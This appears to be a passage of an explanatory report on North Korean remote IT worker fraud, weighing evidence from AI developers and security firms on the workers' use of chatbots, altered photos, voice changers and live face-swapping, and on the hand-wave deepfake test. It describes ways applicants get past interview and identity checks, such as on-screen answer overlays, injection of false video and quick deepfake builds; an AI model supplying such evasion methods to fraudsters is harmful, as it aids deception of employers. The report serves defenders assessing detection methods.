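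The Justice Department announced the Florida indictment on the same day in January 2025 that the FBI warned of face-swapping in video interviews. The announcement refers readers to the FBI's new guidance but does not itself mention AI, although investigators had evidently seen face-swapping somewhere.

A specific account of how a worker passed a check is better evidence than the lack of one. If A.P. personally appeared on camera for an interview, the team did not need a deepfake for it. The St. Louis group's $88 million shows that the scheme could make a lot of money before cheap live face-swapping was available, but not how much more the workers can earn with AI. The Ohio case may be more informative if it goes to trial, because the alleged scheme continued for about six months after the FBI's first report of face-swapping.

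## What companies and tests have found about the AI tools

AI companies can see what the workers type into their chatbots, and security firms have watched some of the interviews and gone through the workers' files. There is strong evidence that the workers use AI to help them write and code and to alter photographs. There is also some evidence of live face-swapping, but not much.

### What the workers asked chatbots to do

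In early 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned dozens of accounts whose users had asked its models for help with nearly every stage of getting and keeping a job. According to OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), they wrote résumés and cover letters for particular openings, invented references, and drafted social media posts to recruit people who would host laptops or lend an identity. They appear to have used the models to answer questions during interviews and, once hired, to write code and messages to colleagues. They also asked for excuses for avoiding video calls, logging in from unauthorised countries and working odd hours. OpenAI did not see them use its speech-to-speech tools.

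In June 2025 OpenAI published a second case study under the same title. By then the main operators were trying to automate résumé writing, using job descriptions and profiles of their fake applicants. Another group, probably contractors and possibly including people in Africa, used ChatGPT to complete applications and to write messages asking the main operators about payment. Some users researched tools that can feed other video into a live call, which might get someone past a video identity check. OpenAI could not tell whether any of these schemes had succeeded.

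OpenAI could not determine the users' nationalities or locations either. It connected them to North Korea because they behaved like the IT workers that Microsoft and Google had already described. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since other employment fraudsters also use VPNs, false references and remote desktop software.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began with accounts that had come to light through public reporting and found more through private exchanges of threat information. It did not publish the number of accounts, but Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) breaks down what the workers used Claude for:

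| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (servers and databases) | 3% |

About 80% of the use was consistent with someone who already had a job. The FBI's warnings mention AI mostly in applications and interviews, but on these accounts the workers used it far more for the job itself.

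Anthropic concluded that these workers "do not appear to be able to write code" or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, and Anthropic argues that AI has removed this bottleneck. Its examples, which it labels as simulated, include questions about how to check whether a programming language is installed and what a smiley means.

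These requests show what the workers wanted help with, but not whether they could have managed without it. Competent programmers also ask chatbots about unfamiliar tools, and a worker who needed little help would have left few traces for Anthropic to find. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, published in June 2025 and named after the company's label for the IT workers, describes them as highly skilled and reports that some employers had considered them among their most talented staff, though a chatbot may have done some of the work that impressed those employers. Anthropic's evidence shows at most that some workers relied on Claude for basic tasks and still kept their jobs.

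The developers' newer reports are more useful for understanding the limits of this evidence than for learning about the IT workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same people may use different AI models at different points in an operation, so one developer may see only part of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents the most notable and novel cases from December 2025 to August 2026, not typical ones, so it can't be used to estimate how common a practice is. Anthropic also found criminals using access keys stolen from its customers, which makes the criminals' activity look like the customers' own.

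In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that within a year malicious users would be running models on their own computers, where developers cannot watch them. Anthropic's 2026 cases show that spies and criminals were still using Claude after that year had passed, but Anthropic cannot count those who had stopped using it.

### Watching the interviews

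The best evidence of AI use in interviews comes from the workers' own recordings. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes several groups, probably based in China, that used at least 22 personas and very probably held jobs at ten or more organisations. One group applied to over 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025.

The workers recorded their video calls, and the recordings show them pasting transcripts of the interviewer's questions into ChatGPT. They then read out the answers, often word for word and sometimes even when the answers were wrong. They had also set up a customised ChatGPT assistant for each persona so that its answers would fit the invented life story.

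Recorded Future had stronger evidence than OpenAI for attributing this activity to North Korea. Some passwords looked random but spelled Korean words, such as "my mother", when typed on a Korean keyboard, and some users checked the time in Pyongyang.

In one recording, a manager praises a worker's coding but complains about last-minute absences and poor communication. The praise suggests that some workers could do part of the job themselves, but they also got help from each other, so the manager may have been praising a colleague's code or ChatGPT's. The absences were probably due to job interviews, which the workers tended to choose over meetings at an existing job when the two clashed. One worker was logged in to the email and Slack accounts of "Patrick", who had a job at an AI company, while interviewing elsewhere as "Michael Brown".

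In June 2025, Nisos, a firm that investigates employment fraud, interviewed a suspected North Korean for a job as an AI architect and asked about a fictitious recent hurricane in Florida. The applicant looked at another screen and began, "How can I say?", as with other questions that a script would not cover, according to Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026). Nisos concluded that the applicant was waiting for a chatbot, but a colleague typing an answer could have caused the same delay.

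Nisos then worked with law enforcement and used the applicant as an unwitting source for several months. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* attributes the group behind the applicant to North Korea with high confidence because the technical traces and methods match earlier campaigns. Nisos (2026) counted at least 166,893 applications, 21,645 interviews and 76 job offers for a group of up to 22 people between December 2024 and September 2025.

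The applicants received about one offer for every 2,200 applications, or one for every 285 interviews. (Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives 0.35% as the share of applications that led to an offer, but that is the share of interviews. The share of applications is under 0.05%.) AI-written résumés may help explain how so few people applied for so many jobs and got an interview 13% of the time. They almost never got an offer after an interview, whatever help they had during it.

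Some members of the group used software that overlaid ChatGPT's answers transparently on the video call, so they could read them while appearing to look at the interviewer. This makes an older warning sign, eyes that move as if reading, less useful. In other interviews an American appeared on camera while a North Korean supplied the technical answers remotely, and such a team can also use a chatbot for the English.

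*How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams*, published by the identity company Okta in April 2025, lists the kinds of online services used by facilitators whom US authorities and other trusted parties had identified as working for North Korea. The facilitators signed in to chatbots, translation and messaging tools, résumé checkers, automatic form-fillers and services that stage mock interviews.

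Okta could not see what facilitators did after logging in to the services, so it had to infer their activity. It suggests, for instance, that they may post fake job advertisements to study honest applicants' résumés and learn what gets past employers' screening software. This is plausible because some of the services are meant for recruiters.

Okta sells identity checks and built some of what it learned into its products. Nisos, Recorded Future, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks also sell services that their reports recommend or advertise. All these companies have an interest in making the workers sound sophisticated, which is a reason to trust their specific observations more than their general descriptions. The account of a worker reading out a wrong answer, for example, does little to serve that interest. AI developers have their own interest, since the claim that someone could hold an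 engineering job only because of Claude also makes Claude look capable.

### Altered photographs and voices

Several firms have found altered photographs. In October 2024, Microsoft found a public online repository containing real and AI-enhanced pictures of suspected workers, résumés, payment records and instructions for identity theft. The workers appeared to have used the AI application Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make more professional portraits. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) shows two résumés for supposedly different people with the same portrait against different backgrounds.

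The security firm Palo Alto Networks found scores of email addresses probably linked to North Korean IT workers in data leaked from an AI image-editing service. Recorded Future found profile pictures from a face-swapping website on a worker's computer. Faking still pictures is common, which isn't surprising because a forger can spend an hour on a picture and throw away bad attempts, whereas face-swapping in an interview has to work immediately.

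There is less evidence about how much the altered pictures help. Biometric Update's *GitHub reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* reports that one North Korean team recorded its attempts to verify fake identities on email and networking sites, and that just over 40% succeeded. That figure covers the whole forgery, including the fake passports, so it does not show how much AI contributed.

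Microsoft has also observed the workers using voice-changing software in interviews to hide their accents. As of June 2025, it had not seen first-hand anyone combining an AI voice with AI video, but it thought this could let workers do interviews themselves instead of paying someone to stand in. Its March 2026 report lists live deepfake video among the things malicious users do in general, but its specific North Korean examples involve only photographs and voices.

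### Live face-swapping

According to Palo Alto Networks, live face-swapping lets one worker interview for the same job several times with different faces and keeps the worker's real face off wanted posters.

In one of the more detailed cases, a Polish AI company interviewed two candidates who used false faces. The interviewers suspected that both were the same person, partly because the second was noticeably more confident when asked the same technical questions as the first. Palo Alto Networks judged that the technical traces fitted North Korean IT workers, but it relied on details published in a newsletter, *The Pragmatic Engineer*. Okta also refers to recordings of live deepfakes that it "strongly suspected" were North Korean creations. ESET's observations and stronger evidence from the Japanese police also point to North Korean involvement.

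These accounts show that some North Korean IT workers have used live face-swapping, but not how often. The group Nisos investigated handled more than 21,000 interviews, and Nisos' summaries of its methods mention chatbots, accent training and American stand-ins, but not live face-swapping. Recorded Future concluded that several people were behind the personas of the group it investigated because different individuals appear in the recordings, an inference that would be risky if they had been swapping faces. These are only two investigations, but they suggest that a team can run a large operation without the technique.

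Live deepfakes for job interviews are easy to make. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, tested how long a beginner would need to make one. A researcher with no experience of image manipulation did it in 70 minutes, using free tools and a five-year-old computer, and could switch between several invented faces. More time and a much more powerful graphics processor made the result more convincing.

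This was one person's demonstration, and Unit 42 did not test whether the face would fool an unsuspecting interviewer. But it shows that a North Korean team with months to practise would face no serious technical obstacles, only the flaws that appear when the person moves.

### Does waving a hand expose a false face?

Face-swapping software typically finds points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth in each frame of video, then draws the new face to fit them. A hand in front of the face hides some of these points, so the software may misplace or distort the new face. The software also has to detect which parts of the picture show the hand and leave them unchanged. If it fails, it may draw the false face over the fingers or let the real face show through.

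Unit 42 saw this happen in its demonstration and found three other weaknesses: rapid head movements, sudden changes in lighting, and a slight delay between lips and voice. Passing a hand over the face seemed to be the most effective test. The researchers also suggest asking applicants to tilt an ear towards a shoulder, or to look up or down, because the software handles those angles less well.

These results support the FBI's advice to use this test, but Unit 42 did not report a detection rate, so they don't show how reliable it is. Unit 42 cites Govind Mittal and colleagues at New York University, who recommend fast head movements, exaggerated expressions and changes of light. It says the resulting flaws help people spot fakes "with high accuracy". That is encouraging, but it applies to those movements and the software of the time. An interviewer would need to know how often the hand test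 misses a current false face and how often it casts doubt on a real one. An ordinary virtual background can also make a moving hand flicker or partly disappear, so the interviewer should watch the face instead of the edges of the hand.

Newer software may well do better. A program that accurately separates the hand from the face can keep the hand in front, and Unit 42 warned in 2025 that the limitations of live deepfakes were "rapidly diminishing". In March 2026 Microsoft still advised companies that deepfake systems tend to fail when something passes over the face. But Microsoft's list of weaknesses starts with the same four as Unit 42's, in the same order and under nearly the same headings, so it may repeat the 2025 finding and should not count as a new test. An employer in late 2026 has no good reason to assume that the hand test works as well as it did in the demonstration.

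Recorded Future's *Synthetic Identities* reports that independent tests found many identity-checking services overstating their ability to detect deepfakes. They overstated it most for injection attacks, in which the fraudster feeds false video directly into the software instead of holding something up to a camera. Live face swaps in video interviews normally work this way.

The hand test is still worth a few seconds because a face that visibly breaks apart is strong evidence of a fake, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that an applicant is genuine. If the test exposed 80% of live face swaps but only a quarter of North Korean applicants used one, it would expose 20% of all North Korean applicants. It would miss the rest, including paid stand-ins and workers who showed their own faces.
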